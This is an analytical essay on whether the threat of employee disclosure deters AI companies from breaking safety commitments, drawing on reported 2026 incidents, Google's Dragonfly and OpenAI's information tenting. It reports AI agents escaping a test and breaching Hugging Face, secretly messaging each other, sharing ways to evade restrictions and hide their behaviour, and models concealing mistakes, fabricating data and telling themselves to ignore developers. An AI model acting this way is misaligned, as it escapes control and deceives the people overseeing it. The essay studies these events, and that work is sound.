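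The exit terms broke no safety commitment, so the episode shows only that OpenAI can quickly reverse an unpopular practice once outsiders know about it. Some of the change seems to have lasted. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report AI safety concerns and treats retaliation as misconduct, though a written policy doesn't prove that employees can use it safely. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement terms against staff who raise safety concerns may be partly a response to what happened at OpenAI. If so, it is an example of general deterrence, but Anthropic could also have made the promise on principle.

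### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026, and when

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' true abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

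Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference:

1. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI server that stores software packages.
2. On July 4 their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used.
3. On July 8 the agents found another way to communicate, and later broke out again.
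4. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected.
5. On July 19 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its server again.
6. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents.

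Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was therefore public four days before OpenAI understood its part in the attack. Until July 20, OpenAI was silent because it did not know about its role, at least in the Hugging Face breach. Willison had written about that role by July 22, so the company admitted it within about two days of finding out. In *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face*, Moon (2026) reported on July 29 that the agents had also breached other services. The technical report came out in late August.

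By contrast, OpenAI confirmed another incident only after the press had reported it. On September 4, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that agents had begun taking over DseWiki, a German site for programmers, in May. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reported the company's confirmation on September 5.

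| | Hugging Face intrusion | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI learned of its agents' role | July 20 | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters' sources |
| First public report | July 16, by Hugging Face | September 4, by Reuters |
| OpenAI's public admission | By July 22 | By September 5 |
| Did outsiders already know when OpenAI found out? | Yes, the victim had announced a breach | Probably not, since researchers found the edits in late August |

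OpenAI disputes parts of this account. Four people told Reuters that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation, and OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged one. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that employees had also complained that executives pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that doesn't address the complaint about executives. The company did not say when it learned of the wiki incident. It said the incident resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define one. Koch and his co-authors quote Altman's response to the delays, "We have not been as fast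 as we would have liked."

### The accidents and the silence

Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face, so the threat of disclosure could not have deterred the attack. The threat can still give leaders a reason to spend more on preventing accidents. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their tests.

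Employees had been complaining about security to top leaders and the board since before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. The employees were worried that foreign governments and other outsiders would obtain OpenAI's secrets, not that agents would escape. Still, if leaders had been very afraid that these employees would go public, they would probably have made security a higher priority. The accidents are therefore slight evidence against deterrence, because they suggest that the threat of disclosure did not make OpenAI careful enough.

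The silence about the wiki was a choice, which a simple model helps to explain. Suppose admitting an incident costs a company A, getting caught hiding it costs L, and the chance of getting caught is q. The expected cost of silence is q × L, so a company that cares only about its own costs stays silent when q is less than A/L. If admitting the incident costs $20 million and getting caught costs $80 million, such a company stays silent when the chance of getting caught is below 25%.

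After the Hugging Face intrusion, the chance of exposure (q) was close to 100%, because the victim knew about the attack and had good reason to look for the attacker. OpenAI admitted its role almost immediately. In the wiki case, leaders might have put q at 10%. Silence would then have an expected cost of $8 million, compared with $20 million for an admission.

This is the best evidence from the 2026 incidents that exposure affects what an AI company does, because the same company behaved differently within two months when the chance of exposure was different. But there are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. Breaking into another company's systems is much more serious than filling a little-used wiki with messages. OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to cancel the stolen credentials, so it would have been hard to keep its role secret. And the model explains the timing of an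 admission, which doesn't explain why a company keeps a safety commitment.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke any commitment by staying silent. Nolan found no American law that required it to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Constantin notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category. If OpenAI's leaders thought they had no duty to report the incident, they had less to fear from an employee revealing that they hadn't reported it.

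OpenAI's leaders seem to have had little fear of disclosure by employees in particular. Staff knew about the wiki for weeks, yet it became news only after outside researchers searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents and found the edits. Employees then made the story much harder to dismiss by confirming that the company had known. The researchers could infer OpenAI's involvement from server logs and the agents' usernames, but only insiders could say when its officials had found out.

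Representative Pat Ryan has said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI refused to answer. A company that thinks its staff might talk is safer refusing to answer than issuing a false denial. But a cautious lawyer would recommend refusing in most disputes, so the refusal is little evidence of what OpenAI's leaders feared.

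### Reports that followed the exposures

On September 16, twelve days after the Reuters article, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from the previous October. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily and hoped to inform shared standards and regulations.

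Another possible reason follows from the model. Once outside researchers had shown they could find traces of OpenAI's agents on the internet, every incident the company hadn't disclosed became more likely to be exposed. If q rose from 10% to 40% in the example, the expected cost of silence would rise from $8 million to $32 million, and admitting the incident would become cheaper than staying silent.

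However, only half of the six incidents fit this explanation well. In three, models used outside services by uploading data to public file-hosting sites, sharing a workbook in the same way, or searching public code for leaked access keys. The other three took place inside OpenAI. In one, models in training tried to conceal their mistakes and invented missing data. In another, an unreleased model's summaries of its own work included instructions to itself to ignore messages from developers. Outside researchers would have had almost no chance of finding these three. OpenAI may have published them because it feared employees would disclose them, wanted to be open, or thought a fuller list would look better than a partial one. It had also publicly promised a disclosure policy, which would have seemed hollow without any disclosures.

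OpenAI's new policy could strengthen the threat of insider disclosure. Any employee may flag an incident for review. OpenAI says it will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. If it misses a deadline, an employee can point to a specific broken promise, which nobody could do in the wiki case. But the company decides how to classify each incident, and the longer process for complex cases involving third parties has no fixed deadline. Since the wiki belonged to a third party, OpenAI might have been able to wait several weeks even under the new rules. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders, who may themselves want to keep the incident quiet.

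News of incidents at an Australian Medicare site and on US government websites followed later in September. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about these when it published its list of six. If it did, it left out cases that would have been far more embarrassing than most of those it included.

Other companies disclosed incidents after Hugging Face's announcement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own, and that Meta described a model that had broken into a real company with the same name as the fictitious one in its test. Anthropic traced three cases to the same cause as Meta's, which was that a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models internet access.

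This is close to the prompt self-reporting that general deterrence would predict, because nobody had publicly accused Anthropic or Meta. Both could see how much attention OpenAI's incident had received. Staff at Irregular presumably knew what had gone wrong, and the companies that the models had attacked might have found out on their own. But Anthropic may also have reported its breaches because it thought other developers needed the warning. It stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, a sacrifice that would be hard to explain by fear of embarrassment alone.

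### Influence without a secret

Employees can change what a company does by persuading its leaders or making them worry about resignations, without threatening to disclose anything. Leaders also respond to politicians, customers and public opinion. Fear of disclosure is a plausible explanation for a company keeping a safety commitment only if employees know something that its leaders want to hide.

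The policy changes that researchers at OpenAI take credit for don't meet this condition. Fear of a leak couldn't explain them, because Greg Brockman's political donations and OpenAI's position on state legislation were public, as was much of the criticism. Persuasion, the bargaining power of scarce researchers, and the political backlash against AI are all possible explanations. An administration source quoted by Curi complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, so at least one outsider thought they had influence.

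Security is a better test of persuasion, because OpenAI's employees had spent years trying to persuade the company to improve it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the company had recently begun to change its strategy, according to two people familiar with the matter. By then it had suffered the Hugging Face incident and had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. These events and the scrutiny that followed probably did more to bring about the change than the employees' earlier warnings. Employees may still have contributed, since leaders who have ignored a problem can act faster if someone on staff has already worked out what to do.

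Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with the warning about gambling with people's lives, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that can improve itself. He also thought people were underestimating what AI could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo put the views of Coxon's posts at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI received.

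Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

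Amodei could agree with Coxon at little risk because Coxon had criticised a strategy that Anthropic pursues openly. Responding to an employee who had revealed a skipped test would have been much harder. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how leaders would react if a breach were exposed. Leaders can learn more from it about how willing their staff are to speak. In 2024 all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, whereas in 2026 current Anthropic employees, including a team leader, publicly agreed with Coxon just after he had denounced the company. Leaders who saw this should probably think it more likely that someone would disclose a serious breach. But sharing an opinion is much safer than sharing a confidential document, and in October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

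The sources who spoke to Mills for the November article about unreleased models went further than Coxon by describing internal test results and debates. Some employees of frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mills had more than two dozen sources, so leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI now have good reason to expect that any major argument about safety will reach a reporter.

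An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. The threat of disclosure is supposed to produce this sort of restraint. Anthropic probably lost time in a close race, and few outsiders would have known if it had gone ahead without the extra security. The claim is somewhat more credible now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, since a false statement could mislead investors.

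But nothing links the delay to fear of insiders. Anthropic's leaders may have been afraid that someone would steal the model, or that it would escape. Or they may have agreed with their staff, since Amodei has publicly argued for pacing the development of frontier AI. Altman has also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. OpenAI's new safety requirements, which it mentioned in its reply to Mills, have just as many possible explanations. To show that the threat of disclosure mattered, we would need to know what the leaders had planned before they considered that insiders might talk.

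Mills also reports a debate over whether the companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some employees consider internal use safer. It would also make outsiders more dependent on those employees for information.

### Bosworth's remark about leaks

While taking questions from employees in early 2025, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that people often expect a leak to put pressure on the company to change things, but that "the opposite is more likely." Alex Heath of The Verge obtained a recording, and Grassley (2026) quotes Heath's article in a letter to Meta's leaders.

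Bosworth was speaking about leaks in general, to an audience that included potential leakers. An executive who wants fewer leaks has a reason to call them useless whether or not they are, and Bosworth would have had even more reason to discourage them if they did force Meta to change. The remark therefore doesn't show whether leaks have that effect.

It may still have been sincere. Managers who give in to one leak can expect more, so a company might refuse to change course after a leak even when it agrees with the criticism. A reputation for stubbornness would discourage employees who leak to change a decision, but not those who want to warn the public or see the company punished.

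Deterrence could still work even if Bosworth was right, because he was describing what happens after a leak, when the company has already made its decision and may want to defend it. An executive who would never reverse a decision because of a leak might still avoid making one that would look terrible in a newspaper. Only a company's decisions can show whether it fears leaks, since a denial may just reflect how it wants its employees to think about them.

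Meta's actions suggest that leaks harm it. In a letter that Grassley attached to his own, lawyers for two former employees say that Bosworth complained of a "tremendous number of leaks", and they cite a March 2025 report that Meta was building a team to look for insider threats. The lawyers are not neutral, since they accuse Meta of firing their clients for whistleblowing, and some of the leaks may have concerned product plans rather than misconduct. But Meta would have little reason to pay for such a team if leaks were harmless.

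Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who had spoken publicly about risks to children, testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. In March 2026, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and awarded the state $375 million, according to the state's justice department. It is unclear from the verdict how much his testimony influenced the jury. But leaders deciding whether to break a promise would probably worry more about a former employee testifying in court than about another leaked recording.

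## Compartmentalization: limiting who knows

A company that fears disclosure can tell fewer people what it is doing. Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each employee sees only what they need for their project. Companies often do this to protect secrets from spies and competitors, but whatever the reason, it weakens the threat of disclosure.

### Fewer witnesses with less evidence

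If only 10 people instead of 40 knew about the breach in the earlier example, the chance of disclosure would fall from 70% to 26%, and the expected cost would fall from $176 million to $66 million, making the breach profitable.

Dividing information also leaves each employee with less evidence. An engineer might know that a model failed a test, but not whether a later version passed or what the company told its regulator. Many people in this position would doubt their suspicions and say nothing.

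A leak from a small group is also easier to trace. If a newspaper publishes a document that only ten people could open, the company can question all of them in a day. It would have much more trouble finding the source among 1,000. Employees know this, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October has probably reminded its staff of the risk.

These effects multiply. Suppose fear of being identified lowers each of the 10 people's chance of speaking from 3% to 1%, and incomplete evidence lowers the chance that outsiders believe them from 50% to 25%. The chance of disclosure is then about 10%, and the expected cost of the breach is $12 million, 93% less than at the start.

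Members of a small group can't easily assume that somebody else will speak, which is a drawback for the company. In the version of the example where willing employees wait for each other, the chance of disclosure was 31% with 40 people and would be 26% with 10, so the company would gain little from the smaller number alone. It would have to rely on employees having weaker evidence and fearing that they would be traced.

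### Google's Dragonfly project

People inside a company who could stop a breach need much the same information as those who might disclose it. Google's Dragonfly project, for example, was a search engine for China that would have censored information about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest, and linked people's searches to their phone numbers. Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff about it, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which draws on four people who worked on the project.

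Yonatan Zunger, the only one of the four to give his name, was a senior engineer responsible for reviewing Dragonfly's effects on privacy. He said that Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Beaumont's team also kept the groups working on Dragonfly apart and discouraged them from discussing even technical matters with each other except through his staff.

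The reviewers still wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, warning that Google would have to operate within China's system of policing and surveillance and might find it impossible to resist government requests. Zunger planned to discuss the report with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other senior leaders. But the meeting took place in June 2017 without Zunger or the security team, because nobody had told them about it. He thought this was deliberate.

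Google disputed the story. A spokesperson for Google (2018) called Dragonfly "exploratory" and said that the company had consulted many privacy and security engineers and would not launch any product without a full privacy review. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, denied that anyone had sidelined the reviewers. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) pointed out that Sengupta did not mention his own leading role in the project. Google's statement and Zunger's account could both be largely true, because a company can consult its reviewers and still exclude them from a crucial meeting.

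Reviewers did have an effect once they knew enough. Google had been using data from the Beijing-based website 265.com to help decide what Dragonfly should block. Members of the privacy team complained that the company had kept this secret from them, and Google shut the data system down, according to *Google reportedly halts Chinese data collection program after ongoing pressure from employees* (Gallagher, 2018). The press had already exposed Dragonfly by then, so the privacy team probably had more influence than it would have had a year earlier.

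Compartmentalization may also have kept information from the top of the company. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who sat on the board of its parent company, said he knew nothing about Dragonfly until The Intercept revealed it. Beaumont had told the project's staff that Brin wanted to return to China, but they weren't allowed to discuss the matter with Brin, Pichai or Google's legal chief. Two of The Intercept's sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position. A board that hears about a project only from the person running it can't easily find out whether it has been misled, and employees can't correct what it has been told.

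Google kept Dragonfly secret for more than 18 months. If 300 people knew about it, one leak in 18 months works out to about 0.2% per person per year. At that rate, a project known to 40 people would have had about a one in eight chance of leaking in the same time. This is a rough estimate from a single case, and including secret projects that never leaked would lower the rate.

### Warnings that don't reach the right people

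Information can fail to reach the people who need it even when nobody is hiding it. In late May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know about the agents' message board, and the company restarted the tests.

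OpenAI doesn't blame compartmentalization for this, and a warning can fail to reach the right people at any large company. But rules against sharing information would make such failures more common. An employee who sees something odd may not know which other team it concerns, or may not have permission to ask.

A company could put safety reviewers inside each project, where they would see what the engineers see. OpenAI did something like this in 2026 when it split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The case for such a move, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that a central team's warnings can be filed and then ignored, while reviewers who work beside the engineers understand the models better. However, reviewers inside a project may answer to the people running it, and they may not notice when other projects have the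 same fault.

### OpenAI's information tenting

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", a system in which employees can see only the projects they have clearance for. One such project was o1, a model developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Employees could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed their work together.

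The same person said that OpenAI later began giving more people access to the specific things they needed. This probably made work easier, but its effect on disclosure is unclear. The few people who knew everything about a project under the stricter system could have been excellent witnesses. More people now know something about a project, but fewer may know enough to prove a breach.

The reported motive was fear of espionage. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says that OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024, the year American authorities warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to obtain their data. The tightening sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI said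 the measures were not a response to any particular incident.

The DeepSeek episode doesn't explain tenting very well. OpenAI had already restricted access to o1 the year before, and limiting what employees tell each other doesn't stop a competitor from distilling a model through the public product. The general fear of spies is a better explanation, and other evidence supports it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls. So employees, the potential whistleblowers, were themselves asking the company to restrict access.

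Leaks to the press may have been another reason OpenAI restricted information internally. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described the company as very secretive and under intense scrutiny. He said the media regularly broke news OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI divided information between separate workspaces on Slack, its internal messaging system, with several levels of permission. Even a company with no misconduct to hide can dislike such leaks, because they spoil product launches.

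### The case for restricting access

The formula for the chance of disclosure also applies to theft. If 1,000 employees can copy a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of being bribed, blackmailed or hacked, the chance that a thief gets access through at least one of them is 63%. If only 50 employees can copy the weights, the chance is 5%. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't get the weights back.

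In October 2026, American federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with planting the recording device that the company had found. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. AI tools make open access more dangerous because they can quickly search code and documents that used to be too large and confusing for a spy to exploit.

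However, employees don't need the weights to expose a broken safety commitment. To show that the company skipped a test, they need its test records and its policy, which would be of little use to someone trying to copy the model. A company can therefore guard its weights closely while letting many employees see how it carries out its commitments.

Dangerous findings are harder to handle. A report that a model can help design a biological weapon might be the best proof that the company should not have released the model, but it might also include instructions a terrorist could use. In most cases the company could share the result widely and restrict the method to a few experts. Employees would then know the model had crossed a threshold, and could object if the company released it anyway.

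### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, argued in April 2025 that companies should not develop the most advanced AI in secret. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* concerns AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument runs as follows:

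1. The leaders of an AGI project will want to keep it secret, because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.
2. AI will do much of the research, so the project will need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly.
3. Only a few dozen people will be responsible for judging whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
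4. Such a small group, working in a hurry, will probably end up with an AI that it wrongly believes to be safe.
5. Even if the AI is safe, the same few people will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

If AI systems run the tests and write the reports, fewer people will know what happened and be able to disclose it, even if the company never restricts access.

Kokotajlo also expected leaders to tell the US president about the project, partly to protect themselves from whistleblowers. A president who first heard about it from an employee might shut it down, but one who had already approved it would see the employee as a traitor. Even full disclosure could then have no effect, because the official with the most power to stop the project would already support it.

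Kokotajlo once thought openness would do harm by making competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would discover the project even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that security experts at major AI companies told him China had probably already penetrated their systems.

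If that is true, secrecy mainly keeps information from the public. But a spy who knows what a model can do may not have its weights, and secrecy that fails against a large intelligence agency like China's may still work against criminals, terrorists and smaller states.

Kokotajlo's proposal allows for this, since he would still keep the weights secure. He wants companies to publish their internal models' best results and a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission. Companies would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use their internal models under heavy monitoring. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models.

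Outside access is the riskiest part of the plan. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so a competitor with one cooperative researcher could start to copy a model that the company had not released. Monitoring might catch large-scale copying, but the copying would be harder to notice if the competitor spread it over many accounts. Publishing results and letting employees comment on them would be much safer and would do more to strengthen the threat of disclosure. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his argument and is even less sure of the particular policies.

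### Separating the motives

Secrecy counts as a harm of whistleblowing only if the company adopts it out of fear of whistleblowers, since it would guard against spies and competitors anyway. Suppose 200 employees would normally see the results of a safety test. The company cuts this to 60 to guard against spies, and then to 40 because it fears that someone will go to the press. If whistleblowing became impossible, 60 people would see the results, so the threat of disclosure accounts for only 20 of the 160 exclusions. But all 160 weaken that threat, and they deprive the company of people who might have noticed a mistake.

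Blaming whistleblowers for all the secrecy at AI companies therefore exaggerates the harm they do, but accepting every company's statement that its secrecy was meant only to stop spies would understate it.

The timing of a restriction can help show whether a company feared espionage or insider disclosure, but it doesn't in OpenAI's case. The company began to tighten security in 2024, when it faced both government warnings about espionage and a public dispute over its exit agreements. A better test would compare companies that face similar espionage threats but different whistleblower laws. If companies covered by California's new protections restricted access to safety records after January 2026, and similar companies elsewhere did not, fear of disclosure would be a likely cause. Even this would be weak evidence, though, because there are so few frontier companies.

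Looking at whom a company excludes may be more useful. A company worried about spies should be most careful with people who could copy its models or are vulnerable to foreign pressure. It has no security reason to show a document to a project's sales staff but withhold it from a safety reviewer who has passed the same background checks. Similarly, it makes sense to keep research methods from competitors, but hiding staff complaints about a skipped test does little to protect against them.

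The clearest evidence of why a company keeps a project secret is what people inside it say. A Google employee with knowledge of Dragonfly told The Intercept that leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations." This suggests that much of the secrecy was aimed at Google's own staff, though it is one anonymous person's view of what others were thinking. The published accounts of tenting at OpenAI don't quote anyone saying anything similar.

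### A test for hard cases

Outsiders often can't tell why a company restricts information. They can still ask whether the information could help somebody cause harm or would embarrass the company, and whether reviewers who don't answer to the project's managers can still see it. A restriction is easier to justify if the information is dangerous and those reviewers keep access.

| Restricted information | Could it help someone cause harm? | Would it embarrass the company? | Do independent reviewers keep access? |
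|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Usually not | They can test the model without being able to copy it |
| OpenAI's work on o1 | Yes, if a hostile state copied the methods | Not obviously | Unclear |
| Dragonfly's risks to users | No | Yes | No, by Zunger's account |
| A 2023 break-in at OpenAI | Probably not, once OpenAI had fixed the weakness | Yes | Staff knew, but the public and the FBI did not |
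| The model behind the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

Dragonfly fails both parts of the test. Telling Google's privacy reviewers about a meeting would not have helped any spy, and the reviewers' job was to find the project's faults.

The 2023 break-in is a milder case. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told its employees about it in April 2023 but did not tell the public or law enforcement. Publishing technical details might have helped other hackers, but admitting the break-in without them would mostly have been embarrassing. Many employees knew about the break-in and could have disclosed it, and it became public about 15 months later.

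The model behind the Hugging Face attack was dangerous, so OpenAI had a good reason to restrict access to it, but it may also have wanted to avoid further embarrassment. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. This restriction makes sense as a safety measure, but it meant that the investigators had to rely on records of what the model had done and could not test how it would behave in other situations. METR, where two of the three work, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse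 their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A company can call almost any information hazardous, so reviewers' access matters. A reviewer who has seen a restricted test result can judge whether it contains dangerous instructions or just shows that a safeguard failed. But access is of limited use to a reviewer with no influence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can't verify whether a model is safe to release, and that companies have no obligation to listen to them. Reviewers also need a way to reach the board or a regulator without going through the project's managers. Zunger knew enough about Dragonfly to write a detailed warning, but when he left Google he didn't know what had become of it.

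## Loyalty screening, leak investigations and dismissals

A company that fears disclosure can try to make sure that the people who know about a breach won't talk, rather than reduce how many people know. Loyalty screening means hiring, promoting, informing or dismissing people according to how likely they seem to disclose.

### Removing the few who might speak

In the 40-person example, each person had the same 3% chance of disclosing the breach. Real employees differ a lot. If 4 of the 40 have a 21% chance each and the other 36 have a 1% chance each, the average is still 3%, but most of the risk to the company comes from those four.

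| Who knows about the breach | Chance of disclosure | Expected cost | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 73% | $182 million | No |
| 36, without four of the least likely to speak | 72% | $179 million | No |
| 36, without the four likeliest to speak | 30% | $76 million | Yes |
| 40, with the four likeliest replaced by people at 1% | 33% | $83 million | Yes |
| 36, without the four likeliest, and with everyone else's chance halved by fear | 17% | $41 million | Yes |

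Keeping four well-chosen people from learning of the breach lowers the company's expected cost almost as much as hiding it from 30 of the original 40, which reduced that cost to $66 million. The company can do this without dismissing anyone, by leaving the four out of a project or promoting someone else to run the testing team. Some of the most worried employees will also resign on their own, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

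An employee who is dismissed after learning of a breach still knows about it, and now has a grievance and no job to lose. Loyalty screening therefore protects a company mainly against the exposure of future breaches.

It also removes people whom an honest company needs. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem inside their organisation, so the employees most likely to call a regulator may also be the most likely to tell their manager that a test went wrong. If one person in a team of ten has a 50% chance of pointing out a botched test and the others have a 5% chance each, the chance that somebody points it out is 68%. Replacing the outspoken member with someone like the other nine lowers that chance to 40%. Leaders who meant to keep a commitment would then be less likely to learn that their staff had broken it by accident.

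### Betrayal and dissent

Some screening is ordinary security. A company that holds valuable model weights has good reason to check whether a new engineer has hidden ties to a foreign government, and to notice if somebody copies files unrelated to their work. Screening for dissent examines opinions and associations, such as whether an employee argued against a release, signed a petition or has friends at an evaluator. A company may sincerely intend to screen only for security risks and still end up screening for dissent.

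Whistleblowing and theft can look the same to a security team. An employee who plans to report a skipped test to the attorney general will collect test logs and internal messages, and so will an employee who plans to sell them. Both may use encrypted apps. The security team sees the copying and the messaging long before it can know what they are for.

Employees' opinions are also a poor guide to who will betray secrets, because a spy has good reason to seem content and a critic has usually stated their views openly. Suppose that 12 of a company's 1,000 employees would give secrets away, and that its 200 open critics are twice as likely to do so as everyone else. Then 4 of the 12 are critics. Dismissing all the critics would remove those 4 along with 196 people who would have kept the company's secrets, and the other 8 would remain.

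Dismissals for real violations can still amount to screening for dissent if violations are common and the company investigates only its critics. Suppose four in five researchers have at some time sent a draft to an outside friend or discussed work on an unapproved app. If the company investigates ten critics and dismisses those who broke the rules, it will dismiss about eight. It would have found about as many violators among ten loyal employees, but it didn't investigate them.

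### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

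In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work requires. The company also spoke of a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details of the information or what the researchers had done with it.

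The researchers responded on October 8 with a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone beyond what their jobs required. Each also described separately what the company had told them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard, and Koch and his co-authors quote Balesni's.

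| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and top executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
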